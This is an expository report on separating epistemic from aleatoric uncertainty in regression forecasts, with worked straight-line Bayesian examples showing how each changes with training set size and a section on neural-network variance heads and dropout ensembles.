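# Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Regression, and How Each Changes with Training Set Size

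## The two kinds of uncertainty in a regression forecast

A regression model predicts a number from other information, such as the power of a wind turbine from the wind speed or the price of a flat from its floor area. It learns from past cases where both the information and the number are known. Its forecasts are almost never exactly right. Two hours with the same wind speed do not yield the same power, so even a model that gave the correct average power for every wind speed would make errors. The uncertainty due to this scatter is called aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. A limited record of past hours is also consistent with more than one relationship between wind and power. Uncertainty about which relationship is correct is called epistemic, from the Greek word for knowledge.

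Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecasting example from earlier work. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% from little data. More records would reduce the epistemic uncertainty in the 20% estimate, but not the aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will rain when the chance is 50%.

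### The curve and the noise around it

Let x stand for the inputs, meaning everything the forecaster has measured before the forecast, and y for the outcome. The usual starting point is

y = f(x) + ε.

Here f(x) is the conditional mean, the average outcome over all cases with input x, and ε is the noise, an individual case's deviation from that average. The noise has mean zero and variance σ²(x). The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguish homoscedastic noise, whose variance is the same at every input, from heteroscedastic noise, whose variance changes with x. Heteroscedastic noise is common in practice. For instance, the error of a laser range-finder grows with distance. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) gives the example of estimating depth from a photograph, where the prediction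 should be far less certain for a blank wall than for a textured scene with strong vanishing lines.

Aleatoric uncertainty at x is the variance of the outcome at that input:

Var(y | x) = σ²(x).

A forecaster who knew f exactly would still face all of it.

Nobody knows f exactly. The modeller has a training set of N cases, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), and a family of candidate models, such as all straight lines or all the functions that a given neural network can compute. Many candidates fit N noisy points about equally well, so Bayesian statistics gives every candidate a weight. The modeller chooses a set of weights, called the prior, before seeing the data, then multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate assigns to the training data and rescales the weights to add up to one. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over models. The more candidates the data rule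 out, the closer together the remaining plausible curves lie. Their spread can also vary with the input, so the curves may nearly coincide at wind speeds that are common in the training set and spread apart at speeds that occur only twice.

This report defines epistemic uncertainty at x as the variance of the plausible curves' heights at that input. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) lists several competing definitions, including the number of models that fit the data and the distance from the examples already seen.

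A single predictive distribution cannot show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman demonstrate this with a coin. If the coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is one half. If every possible bias is equally likely, averaging over the biases also gives one half. To tell the two cases apart, one has to look at the models before averaging them.

### Adding the parts together

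For variances the bookkeeping is exact. Imagine producing a possible outcome in two steps: draw a model k from the posterior, then draw y from the distribution that model k predicts at x. Call that distribution's mean mₖ and its variance vₖ, and let M be the average of the means over the posterior. The distance of the outcome from the overall average then has two pieces:

y − M = (y − mₖ) + (mₖ − M).

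Square both sides and average over both steps. The square of the first bracket averages to the mean of the vₖ, since vₖ is by definition the expected squared distance of y from mₖ. The square of the second bracket averages to the variance of the mₖ. There remains the cross term, twice the product of the brackets. With the model held fixed, the second bracket is a constant and the first averages to zero, so the cross term disappears. What is left is the law of total variance:

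total predictive variance = average of the vₖ + variance of the mₖ.

The aleatoric part is the average of the models' noise variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2017) used the law of total variance in this way for neural networks, and Kendall and Gal arrived at the same sum for a finite number of sampled networks. The derivation does not require bell-shaped noise. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (Chen and Yu, 2026) requires only that both terms be finite.

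Suppose the posterior gives equal weight to three models, which at some input predict means of 4, 5 and 6 with noise variances of 1, 1 and 4.

- The aleatoric part is the average noise variance, (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2.
- The average of the means is 5, so the epistemic part is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67.
- The total is 2.67, a standard deviation of about 1.6.

Calculating the total variance directly gives the same result. Under each model, the expected value of y² is the squared mean plus the variance, which gives 17, 26 and 40. These average 27.67, and subtracting the squared overall mean, 25, leaves 2.67.

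The example divides by three to compute the epistemic part because it treats the three models as the whole posterior. If they were a sample from a much larger set of plausible models, the usual statistical correction would be to divide by two, giving 1 instead of 0.67. With few models, the choice of divisor noticeably changes the result. Chen and Yu divide by the full number of models, as this example does.

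The models disagree about the noise as well as the mean, since one of them has a variance four times that of the others. The variance split counts none of this disagreement about noise as epistemic. Chen and Yu illustrate this with two bell curves centred on zero, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. The variance-based epistemic part is exactly zero, although the models differ. A split based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a whole distribution is, would count this difference as epistemic. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that both splits are instances of one generalised law of total variance, with different measures of distance. For regression, the variance split has the advantage that its parts are in the same units as the squared forecast error.

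### Noise depends on what the forecaster measures

Aleatoric uncertainty, as defined above, is the variance of y given x, so it depends on which inputs the modeller chose to record. Many textbooks call it irreducible, but that is true only for a fixed set of inputs.

Chen and Yu built an artificial process that makes the dependence easy to see. The outcome is

y = x sin x + xz + ε,

where z and ε are independent random quantities, each with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. A forecaster who sees only x has to treat the term xz as noise. Its variance is 0.09x², so the total noise variance is 0.09x² + 0.09, which reaches 9.09 at x = 10. Give the forecaster an instrument that reads z and the term becomes part of the conditional mean. The noise variance drops to 0.09 at every x. Over the inputs that Chen and Yu used for testing, the true average falls from 3.093 to 0.090, and nothing about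 the process itself has changed.

Adding a previously unmeasured input z to a regression on x can never raise the average noise variance. The reduction equals the variance of the new conditional mean, E[y | x, z], at fixed x, averaged over x. This is the law of total variance again, applied to z instead of the unknown model.

The guarantee holds on average, but not in every case. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification (predicting a category instead of a number), gives a good example. A 1,000-square-foot flat listed at $10 million will almost certainly not sell, so there is little uncertainty given only those facts. If we also learn that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the chance of a sale may rise to nearly one half, and the forecast for this flat should then become less certain.

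As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so enlarging x tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty. Physics partly determines how much aleatoric uncertainty new inputs could remove. A die roll is random only for a model that ignores the die's exact motion, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes, but some randomness is part of fundamental physical theory, and no added measurement would remove it. A forecaster of wind power or house prices is unlikely to come near that limit.

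### Whether the distinction matters

If the label depends on what the modeller chose to measure, it may not mark a real difference. *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) addresses this doubt for engineers who assess the reliability of structures. It calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (its word for aleatoric) if the modeller foresees no such possibility. The same scatter in the load on a bridge may therefore be labelled differently in a simple model and a detailed one. According to the paper, the concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis", a phrase that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote with approval.

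Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen nonetheless answer their question with a yes. Their practical reason is that labelling the uncertainties inside a given model shows which ones could be reduced. They give more weight to the fact that epistemic uncertainty makes separate events depend on each other. The three-model example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the forecast is for the average of 100 outcomes at the same input instead of a single outcome. The noise largely cancels, and its contribution to the variance falls from 2 to 0.02. The uncertainty about the curve does not cancel, because a curve that is too high for one case is too high for all of them. Its contribution stays at 0.67, so the variance of the average is 0.69. Treating all 100 errors as independent would give a variance of 2.67 / 100, or about 0.027, and understate the standard deviation by a factor of about five.

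The best argument on the other side comes from Bayesian decision theory, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman give it a fair hearing. A grid operator who must commit now to a delivery for the next hour needs the whole predictive distribution, and it makes no difference where the spread came from. That is correct for a single forced decision. But often the operator can wait, decline to forecast, or pay for more information, and then the source of the spread determines what is worth buying. *JUCAL* sets out what each purchase should do:

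| Action | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More training cases | Falls | No effect |
| Better prior knowledge | Falls | No effect |
| More inputs per case | Usually rises | Falls or stays level, on average |
| Less noisy outcomes | Falls, indirectly | Falls strongly |

If the training data is laid out as a spreadsheet, new rows reduce epistemic uncertainty and new columns reduce aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* therefore avoids the common phrase "more data", which could mean either. What counts as a row can also vary. In hospital records that follow patients over time, a row could be a patient or a single reading. Taking readings more often reduces aleatoric uncertainty if each row is a patient, and epistemic uncertainty if each row is a reading. The distinction is useful once the modeller has fixed the inputs and the unit of observation, but probably not before.

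### What should happen as cases accumulate

With those choices fixed, according to textbooks, epistemic uncertainty should fall towards zero as the training set size N grows, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same. Kendall and Gal write that epistemic uncertainty "can be explained away given enough data".

Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the second expectation with a person who repeatedly measures a table with a ruler. Each reading is slightly different, and the thousandth is as noisy as the first. If the errors are independent and centred on the true length, the average of a thousand readings is a much better estimate of that length than any one reading. Averaging reduces the epistemic uncertainty, but the next reading will still scatter around the true length as widely as before.

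Chen and Yu prove that more data lowers epistemic uncertainty on average, where the average is taken over the model's own predictive distribution, so a particular batch of surprising cases may raise it. For the uncertainty to fall to zero, they require that the model family contain the truth and that the posterior concentrate on it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) separates the epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from the part that only data from a different source would reduce. For example, a million records of light winds may not reduce uncertainty about a turbine's power output in a gale.

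The second expectation, that the noise stays the same as N grows, holds for σ²(x) by definition. It is much less certain to hold for a fitted model's estimate of σ²(x), because the modeller has to learn the noise from the same N cases as the curve. *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* describes the same problem with wind loads on buildings. The wind is random, but engineers estimate the statistics of that randomness from historical records, and the estimates improve as the records lengthen.

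## Straight-line regression: an exact calculation of both parts

For most models the posterior has no simple formula and has to be approximated. Straight-line regression with bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of known variance is an exception. Both parts of its predictive variance can be calculated exactly from the training inputs and the noise variance, so simple arithmetic is enough to check how each changes with N.

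### The formulas

The line is f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, where the intercept w₀ and the slope w₁ are the weights the forecaster has to learn. With φ(x) = (1, x) and w = (w₀, w₁), this becomes f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw. The same notation covers any weighted sum of fixed functions, such as a cubic with φ(x) = (1, x, x², x³), and the formulas below hold for all such models.

The forecaster starts from a Gaussian prior over the weights, with mean m₀ and covariance matrix S₀. The posterior is then Gaussian too, as Bishop derives in a textbook on machine learning. Its covariance S and mean m satisfy

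S⁻¹ = S₀⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ / σ²

m = S (S₀⁻¹m₀ + Φᵀy / σ²).

Here Φ is a table with one row φ(xₙ) for each training case, and y is the list of outcomes. The inverse of a covariance matrix measures precision, so the first formula adds the precision of the data to the precision of the prior.

For a straight line, S contains the variance of the intercept, the variance of the slope and the covariance between them. The height of the line at x is w₀ + w₁x, and its variance over the posterior is

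φᵀSφ = Var(w₀) + 2x Cov(w₀, w₁) + x² Var(w₁).

This is the epistemic part. Every candidate line has the same noise variance, so the average over candidates, which is the aleatoric part, is just σ². The law of total variance gives

predictive variance = σ² + φ(x)ᵀSφ(x).

The outcomes y appear in the formula for m but not in the one for S. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) point out in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* that, when the noise is known, the error bars do not depend on the outcomes. A forecaster could therefore calculate the epistemic uncertainty from the inputs before observing any outcomes.

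### From ten cases to ten thousand

In this example, the true relationship is y = 2x + 8 + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1. The N training inputs are the midpoints of N equal slices of the interval from −1 to 1. The forecaster knows the noise variance but not the weights, and uses a flat prior (S₀⁻¹ = 0), which favours no line over any other.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ then has N and the sum of the xₙ² on its diagonal. Off the diagonal it has the sum of the xₙ, which is zero because the inputs balance around the middle. The average of xₙ² is 1/3, to within 1% even at N = 10, so the sum of squares is N/3. Inverting the matrix gives an intercept variance of 1/N, a slope variance of 3/N and no covariance. Therefore

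epistemic variance at x = (1 + 3x²) / N.

The true weights, 2 and 8, do not appear in it. The aleatoric variance is 1 in every cell of the following table, which gives the epistemic variance:

| N | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 30.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.301 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 | 0.0301 |

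Within each column, ten times as many cases divide the epistemic variance by ten and its square root, the standard deviation, by about 3.2. This 1/N law holds for any weighted sum of fixed functions as long as new inputs have the same spread as the old ones, because ΦᵀΦ then grows in proportion to N.

Along a row, the variance grows with x² because an error in the slope shifts the line in proportion to x. At N = 10 the slope has a standard deviation of 0.55, which contributes a standard deviation of 0.55 to the line's height at x = 1 and 5.5 at x = 10. The intercept's standard deviation is 0.32 everywhere and soon becomes negligible by comparison as x increases. The epistemic variance equals the noise variance when N = 1 + 3x², which is 4 cases at x = 1 and 301 at x = 10. This pattern of growth is specific to straight lines. Outside the training range, a more flexible model's variance follows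 a different pattern and is not always larger.

Averaged over the training inputs, the epistemic variance is pσ²/N, where p is the number of weights, whatever the inputs are. This is because the sum of φ(xₙ)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(xₙ) over all cases is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ, which is the identity matrix and has trace p. For the line, the average is 2/N, so the typical standard deviation is 0.45 at N = 10 and 0.014 at N = 10,000. Williams and colleagues prove a version for informative priors, in which p is replaced by an "effective number of parameters" that is never larger than p, because the prior already partly determines the weights.

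With more than a handful of cases, though, a moderate prior barely matters. Bishop works through a similar example with the line 0.5x − 0.3, a noise standard deviation of 0.2 and a prior variance of 0.5 for each weight. The prior gives each weight a precision of 2, and each training case adds 25 to the intercept's precision and about 8 to the slope's. After 20 cases, the data have added 500 and about 167.

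### One more observation

Let z be the input of a new case, and write v(x) for the epistemic variance at x before the new case arrives. The covariance matrix changes to

S_new = S − S φ(z) φ(z)ᵀ S / (σ² + v(z)),

and the epistemic variance at any x changes to

v_new(x) = v(x) − c(x, z)² / (σ² + v(z)),

where c(x, z) = φ(x)ᵀSφ(z) is the covariance between the heights of the line at x and at z. The amount subtracted is a square divided by a positive number, so it is never negative. With known noise, a new observation can therefore never raise the epistemic variance at any input. Bishop credits this result to *An upper bound on the Bayesian error bars for generalized linear regression* (Qazaz, Williams and Bishop, 1997). The 1995 paper by Williams and colleagues already contains a proof that the epistemic variance computed from all the data is never larger than the one computed from any subset.

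The formula also gives the value of a new case before anyone collects it. In the example with ten cases, c(x, z) = 0.1 + 0.3xz. Suppose the forecast of interest is at x = 3, where the epistemic variance is 2.80. An eleventh case would reduce it as follows:

| Input of the new case | Epistemic variance at x = 3 afterwards |
|---|---|
| −1/9 | 2.80 |
| 0 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

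Adding a case at z = −1/9 does not change the uncertainty of the forecast at x = 3, because the heights of the line at −1/9 and at 3 are uncorrelated. This is consistent with Qazaz's (1996) doctoral thesis, *Bayesian error bars for regression*, which says that an added point can reduce the error bars or leave them unchanged. A case at x = 10 reduces the uncertainty of the forecast at x = 3 more than a case at x = 3 does, because it determines the slope more precisely. This holds only if the relationship is a straight line all the way out to 10.

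If the new case has the same input as the forecast, c(x, z) equals v(x) and the update simplifies to v_new = σ²v / (σ² + v), which is always less than σ². As Williams and colleagues show, however large the epistemic variance was at an input, a single observation there brings it below the noise variance, and the total variance below 2σ².

### A thousand cases in the wrong place

The 1/N law holds when the new cases are spread out like the old ones. Adding 990 cases at x = 0 to the first ten lowers the intercept variance from 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the slope variance at 0.3, because cases at x = 0 carry no information about the slope. The epistemic variance at x = 3 therefore falls only from 2.80 to 0.001 + 9 × 0.3 ≈ 2.70, and no number of further cases at x = 0 would bring it below 2.70. If the 1,000 cases were spread evenly over the interval, it would be 0.028, and if half were at −1 and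 half at 1, it would be 0.010.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* constructs an extreme example of this. Every training case has the input 0, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has no effect on the coin flips. More data at input 0 never reduces the uncertainty at input 1, but one observation at input 1 removes it. In a noisy version of the example where one case in a thousand comes from input 1, the training set needs on the order of a thousand cases before the uncertainty at input 1 falls much.

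The location of the data matters more in some models than in others. Williams and colleagues consider a model that predicts a separate constant in each of several non-overlapping bins. Ignoring the prior, its epistemic variance in a bin is σ² divided by the number of cases in that bin, and cases in other bins have no effect. More generally, they derive an approximate rule that the epistemic variance at x is inversely proportional to the density of training inputs around x. They tested the rule on 1,000 cases drawn from a two-humped density, using three models with 16 basis functions each, and the inverse of the epistemic variance closely followed the two humps. The rule broke down where data were sparse. It held where data were dense, but there the epistemic variance was tiny compared with the noise.

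A straight line does not follow this density rule. With half of the inputs at −1 and half at 1, its epistemic variance is (1 + x²)/N, which is smallest at x = 0, where there are no cases. The line uses the cases at both ends to predict the middle, whereas a bin model with no cases in the middle bin could use only its prior there.

### Estimating the noise from the same cases

In practice the forecaster does not know σ² and has to estimate it. The obvious estimate is the average squared residual, where a residual is the gap between a training outcome and the fitted line. This estimate is too small on average, and the epistemic variance determines by how much.

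For a training case with noise εₙ and epistemic variance vₙ at its input, the residual is εₙ minus the fitted line's error at that input. With a flat prior, these two terms have mean squares σ² and vₙ. They are correlated because the case was used in the fit, so its noise contributes (vₙ/σ²)εₙ to the fitted value there. The cross term is therefore −2vₙ, and the expected squared residual is σ² + vₙ − 2vₙ = σ² − vₙ. A new case at the same input was not used in the fit, so its cross term is zero and its expected squared error is σ² + vₙ.

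Since the vₙ average pσ²/N,

average squared training residual = σ²(1 − p/N), on average over training sets.

In the running example, where the true noise variance is 1, this gives:

| N | Line (2 parameters) | Model with 50 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 | 0.995 |

The formula does not apply to the zero, because a curve with more parameters than training cases can pass through every training point and leave no residuals. In both columns the noise estimate rises with N, although the true noise is constant.

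The error in the noise variance also affects the epistemic part, because with a flat prior φᵀSφ is proportional to σ². With 50 parameters and 100 cases, a forecaster who plugs in 0.5 for the noise variance gets an average epistemic variance of 0.25 at the training inputs, instead of the correct 0.5. The total is then 0.75, but the average squared error on new outcomes at those inputs would be 1.5.

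For weighted sums of fixed functions, the standard remedy is to divide the sum of squared residuals by N − p instead of N, which makes the estimate of the noise variance right on average. The estimate still varies from one training set to the next, with a standard deviation of σ²√(2/(N − p)) for Gaussian noise. If the true noise variance is 1, this standard deviation for the line is 0.5 at N = 10 and 0.014 at N = 10,000, so ten cases could easily give an estimate of 0.5 or 1.5.

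A Bayesian forecaster can instead put priors on both the weights and the noise variance. As Bishop notes, the predictive distribution then changes from a Gaussian to a Student's t-distribution. Its heavier tails allow for the noise being larger than it looks. With flat priors on the weights and on the logarithm of the noise variance, the posterior average of the noise variance for a line is the sum of squared residuals divided by N − 4. For ten cases with a sum of 8, the usual estimate is 8/8 = 1, and the posterior average is 8/6 = 1.33.

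This calculation can be badly wrong if the noise varies with x and the model assumes a single σ². Williams and colleagues describe a data set with many cases in one region and a lone case elsewhere. The estimate of σ² comes almost entirely from the crowded region, and the lone case reduces the total variance around it to less than twice that estimate. In the running example, adding an eleventh case at x = 10 reduces the total variance there from 31.1 to 1.97. If the noise variance at x = 10 were actually 25, the forecaster would have almost no evidence of it, and the forecast's spread would be much too narrow.

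### Falling on average, rising after a surprise

With the noise unknown, the epistemic variance depends on the outcomes, and the guarantee that it never rises is lost. The weaker guarantee mentioned earlier, that it falls on average, survives and applies to any model. Let h be the height of the true curve at x, which is uncertain under the posterior. The law of total variance, applied to the next observation, gives

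Var(h) now = average of Var(h) after the observation + variance of the revised forecast of h.

The average is over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability under the model. A variance cannot be negative, so the epistemic variance after the observation is, on average, no larger than before. The expected drop equals the variance of the revised forecast, so the more an observation could change the forecast, the more it is worth making. *Distill-Belief* (2026), a paper on locating the source of a physical field from successive measurements, uses this result to justify stopping once the spread of the posterior is small enough, but warns that a single measurement can increase the spread.

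Suppose, for example, that h is the unknown chance that a flat sells within a month, and that all values of h from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. After three flats in a row sell within a month, the posterior for h has mean 4/5 and variance 0.0267, so the model gives the next flat a 4/5 chance of selling.

- If it sells, the mean rises to 5/6 and the variance falls to 0.0198.
- If it does not sell, the mean falls to 2/3 and the variance rises to 0.0317.

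The average variance is 0.8 × 0.0198 + 0.2 × 0.0317 = 0.0222. The drop of 0.0044 equals the variance of the revised mean. But one time in five the forecaster becomes less certain, because the failure makes a wide range of middle values of h plausible again.

Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, shows that in this kind of model an outcome always reduces the variance if the odds against it were at most 2 to 1. The odds against the unsold flat were 4 to 1, so this condition did not cover it. A 2011 blog post, *Adding more information can make the variance go up*, wrongly listed yes-or-no outcomes among the models in which the variance can only fall, and a reader corrected it in a comment with an example like the one above. A comment on Cook's post adds a rule of thumb that, for small updates, uncertainty rises when the surprise is in the direction of the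 distribution's longer tail. A Gaussian posterior is symmetric, which fits the finding that new data cannot raise the variance for a line with known noise.

In straight-line regression, adding a case can raise the epistemic variance if the noise variance is unknown. The ten cases above have a residual sum of squares of 8 and a posterior average noise variance of 1.33. The epistemic variance at x = 0 is a tenth of that, 0.133. If an eleventh case at x = 0 lies 4 away from the fitted line, the residual sum of squares rises to 22.5, the average noise variance to 3.22, and the epistemic variance at x = 0 to 0.293. Any distance greater than about 1.6 raises the epistemic variance. The 2011 post describes the same mechanism for heavy-tailed noise, where an extreme value is evidence that the variance is high.

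Averaged over the outcomes the model expects for the eleventh case, the epistemic variance falls from 0.133 to 0.121 and the noise variance stays at 1.33. For a Bayesian forecaster, the textbook expectations hold in this sense, with epistemic uncertainty shrinking and the aleatoric estimate staying the same on average under the model's own beliefs. Chen and Yu's proof that epistemic uncertainty falls on average also shows that the aleatoric estimate stays the same on average. The proof applies to a broad family of uncertainty measures, provided the new evidence is independent of the outcome being forecast once the true model is known.

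*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives an example that violates that condition, using two independent fair coins, one for the unknown model and one for the outcome. Before any measurement, knowing the model would not help to predict the outcome, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. A sensor then reports whether the two coins match. Knowing the model would now reveal the outcome, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The new data has increased epistemic uncertainty without changing the total. Something similar could happen in regression if the noise in neighbouring cases is linked, for instance when a gust affects several consecutive power readings.

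### The limit of endless data

Falling on average does not mean falling to zero. That limit, known as posterior consistency, needs the two conditions of Chen and Yu already mentioned: the truth is among the candidates (the model is well specified), and the posterior concentrates on it. Concentration means that, for any tolerance, however small, the total weight of the candidates that differ from the truth by more than the tolerance goes to zero as N grows. Given some technical conditions that rule out extreme candidates, the limits are

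epistemic variance → 0, aleatoric estimate → σ²(x), total → σ²(x).

The running example satisfies these conditions. As N grows, the epistemic variance (1 + 3x²)/N goes to zero at every fixed x, and the noise estimate approaches 1. If all the new cases lie at x = 0, the truth is still among the candidates, but the posterior never concentrates on the true slope, and the epistemic variance at x = 3 levels off at 2.70.

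*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) adds that the aleatoric estimate reaches the right value only if the candidates' noise distributions are flexible enough to match the real one. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) defines an epistemic measure as consistent only if, as the training set grows, it falls in expectation and vanishes in the limit. The paper notes that this requires strong assumptions, since an error caused by a badly chosen model may never appear in the epistemic estimate. The formula for S, for example, contains no outcomes, so if the true relationship is curved, the posterior over straight lines narrows around the wrong line at exactly the same rate as if the relationship were straight.

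Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, tie the 1/N rate to identifiable models, those in which different parameter values always produce different predictions. A straight line is identifiable because changing the intercept or the slope always changes the line. Swapping two hidden units in a neural network, for example, changes its weights but not its predictions, so the network is not identifiable.

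## How neural networks estimate the two parts

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits the training cases. The size and direction of each step depend on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. A network can have millions of weights, and their posterior has no exact formula, so both parts of the predictive variance must be approximated. Usually, an extra output estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between several curves estimates the epistemic part.

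### The variance head

An ordinary regression network has one output, the predicted mean μ(x), and training minimises the average squared error. In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed a network with a second output, the variance head, which predicts the noise variance σ²(x). The loss then has to reward good variances as well as good means. The standard choice is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood: minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted bell curve assigns to the observed outcome. Leaving out a constant, the loss for one case is

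loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

The error term, on the left, divides the squared error by the predicted variance, so an error costs less where the network predicts a lot of noise. With this term alone, the network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere. The log term prevents this because it grows with the variance. For a case with an error of 2, the two terms balance as follows:

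| Predicted variance | Error term | Log term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the squared error, here 4. A network with a smooth variance curve cannot match every case separately, so it predicts roughly the average squared error of the cases around x. As Kendall and Gal point out, the network needs no "uncertainty labels" because it learns the variance from the same outcomes as the mean. But the squared errors are measured from the network's own predicted mean, so where that mean is wrong, the predicted variance includes the error as if it were noise.

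A network output can be any number, while a variance must be positive. Kendall and Gal therefore train the network to predict s = log σ², which turns the loss into

loss = ½ exp(−s)(y − μ)² + ½ s.

If the network outputs s, the logarithm of the variance, any value of s gives a valid variance, and the loss doesn't divide by a number that might be zero. Other researchers get the variance by passing the network's raw output a through the softplus function, log(1 + exp(a)), which is always positive.

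A single network with a variance head estimates only aleatoric uncertainty. Gurevich and Stuke (2019), in *Gradient conjugate priors and multi-layer neural networks*, trained several kinds of network on 20 points from the curve x³, with added noise of standard deviation 3. All the inputs lay between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. The network with only a variance head captured aleatoric uncertainty alone, although there was no training data between −2 and 2. A version that also used dropout, described below, captured epistemic uncertainty from the lack of data as well.

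### Noisy cases and cases not yet learned

The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is

(μ − y) / σ².

A case with a high predicted variance therefore has less influence on the mean curve. Kendall and Gal regard this as an advantage because the network can reduce the influence of wrongly recorded outcomes. The weighting is also correct when the true variance is known. In the exact straight-line formula, a case with noise variance σₙ² adds precision in proportion to 1/σₙ², so noisier cases count for less.

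Early in training, a high predicted variance may only mean that the network has not yet learned the curve in that region. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit after about 100,000 updates. A network trained on the Gaussian loss still fit poorly after 10 million.

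In Seitzer and colleagues' account, the network first finds roughly the best straight line and sets the variance to match the large errors around it. Then one stretch of the curve begins to fit, and the predicted variance there drops. The size of each case's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is its error divided by its predicted variance. If a well-fitted case has an error of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001, its gradient is 100, while a badly fitted case with an error of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09 has a gradient of only 3.3. The badly fitted case therefore has a thirtieth of the influence despite an error thirty times as large, and the network keeps improving the fit where it is already good. In the sine example, this had the same effect as drawing cases from the badly fitted region with a probability of about 0.00001 instead of 0.001.

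Their remedy, the β-weighted loss, multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the modeller chooses. The training procedure treats this factor as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the factor changes the size of the steps but not the variance at which they stop. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β).

With β = 0 this is the original gradient, and with β = 1 the variance disappears from it, leaving the gradient of the squared error. The pulls of the two cases above are:

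| β | Badly fitted case | Well-fitted case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. They also advise monitoring training with the unweighted loss, because the weighted loss does not measure how good the model is.

No value of β is right for every problem, since a large error can come from noise or from a part of the curve that is hard to learn. On a simulated task of predicting how an object slides when pushed, a network trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss gave little weight to some cases by predicting high uncertainty for them. Seitzer and colleagues found that these were the most important cases, because they contained the physical interactions.

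### Four ways of producing a spread of curves

Suppose a procedure supplies T curves, each with its own mean μₜ(x) and noise variance σₜ²(x). The law of total variance then gives the two parts:

aleatoric part = (1/T) Σ σₜ²(x)

epistemic part = (1/T) Σ μₜ²(x) − ((1/T) Σ μₜ(x))².

The same formulas serve for all four procedures below, which differ in what they vary to get the curves.

Monte Carlo dropout varies which units are active. During training, dropout switches off each unit at random with probability p, the dropout rate, and draws a new pattern of switched-off units, called a mask, at every step. Many networks use dropout only in training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also uses it when forecasting, running the same input through the network T times with T different masks. Kendall and Gal justify this as an approximation to the posterior. In their interpretation, training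 selects the distribution closest to the true posterior from a family of simple distributions over the weights.

The dropout rate affects the spread. Suppose 50 units in the last layer each contribute 0.1 to a prediction of 5. Networks with dropout usually scale up the remaining units to keep the average at 5, and the variance of the prediction is then p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions. This gives a standard deviation of 0.24 at p = 0.1 and 0.71 at p = 0.5, although training at a different rate would also change the weights. Nothing in the procedure forces the spread to shrink as the training set grows.

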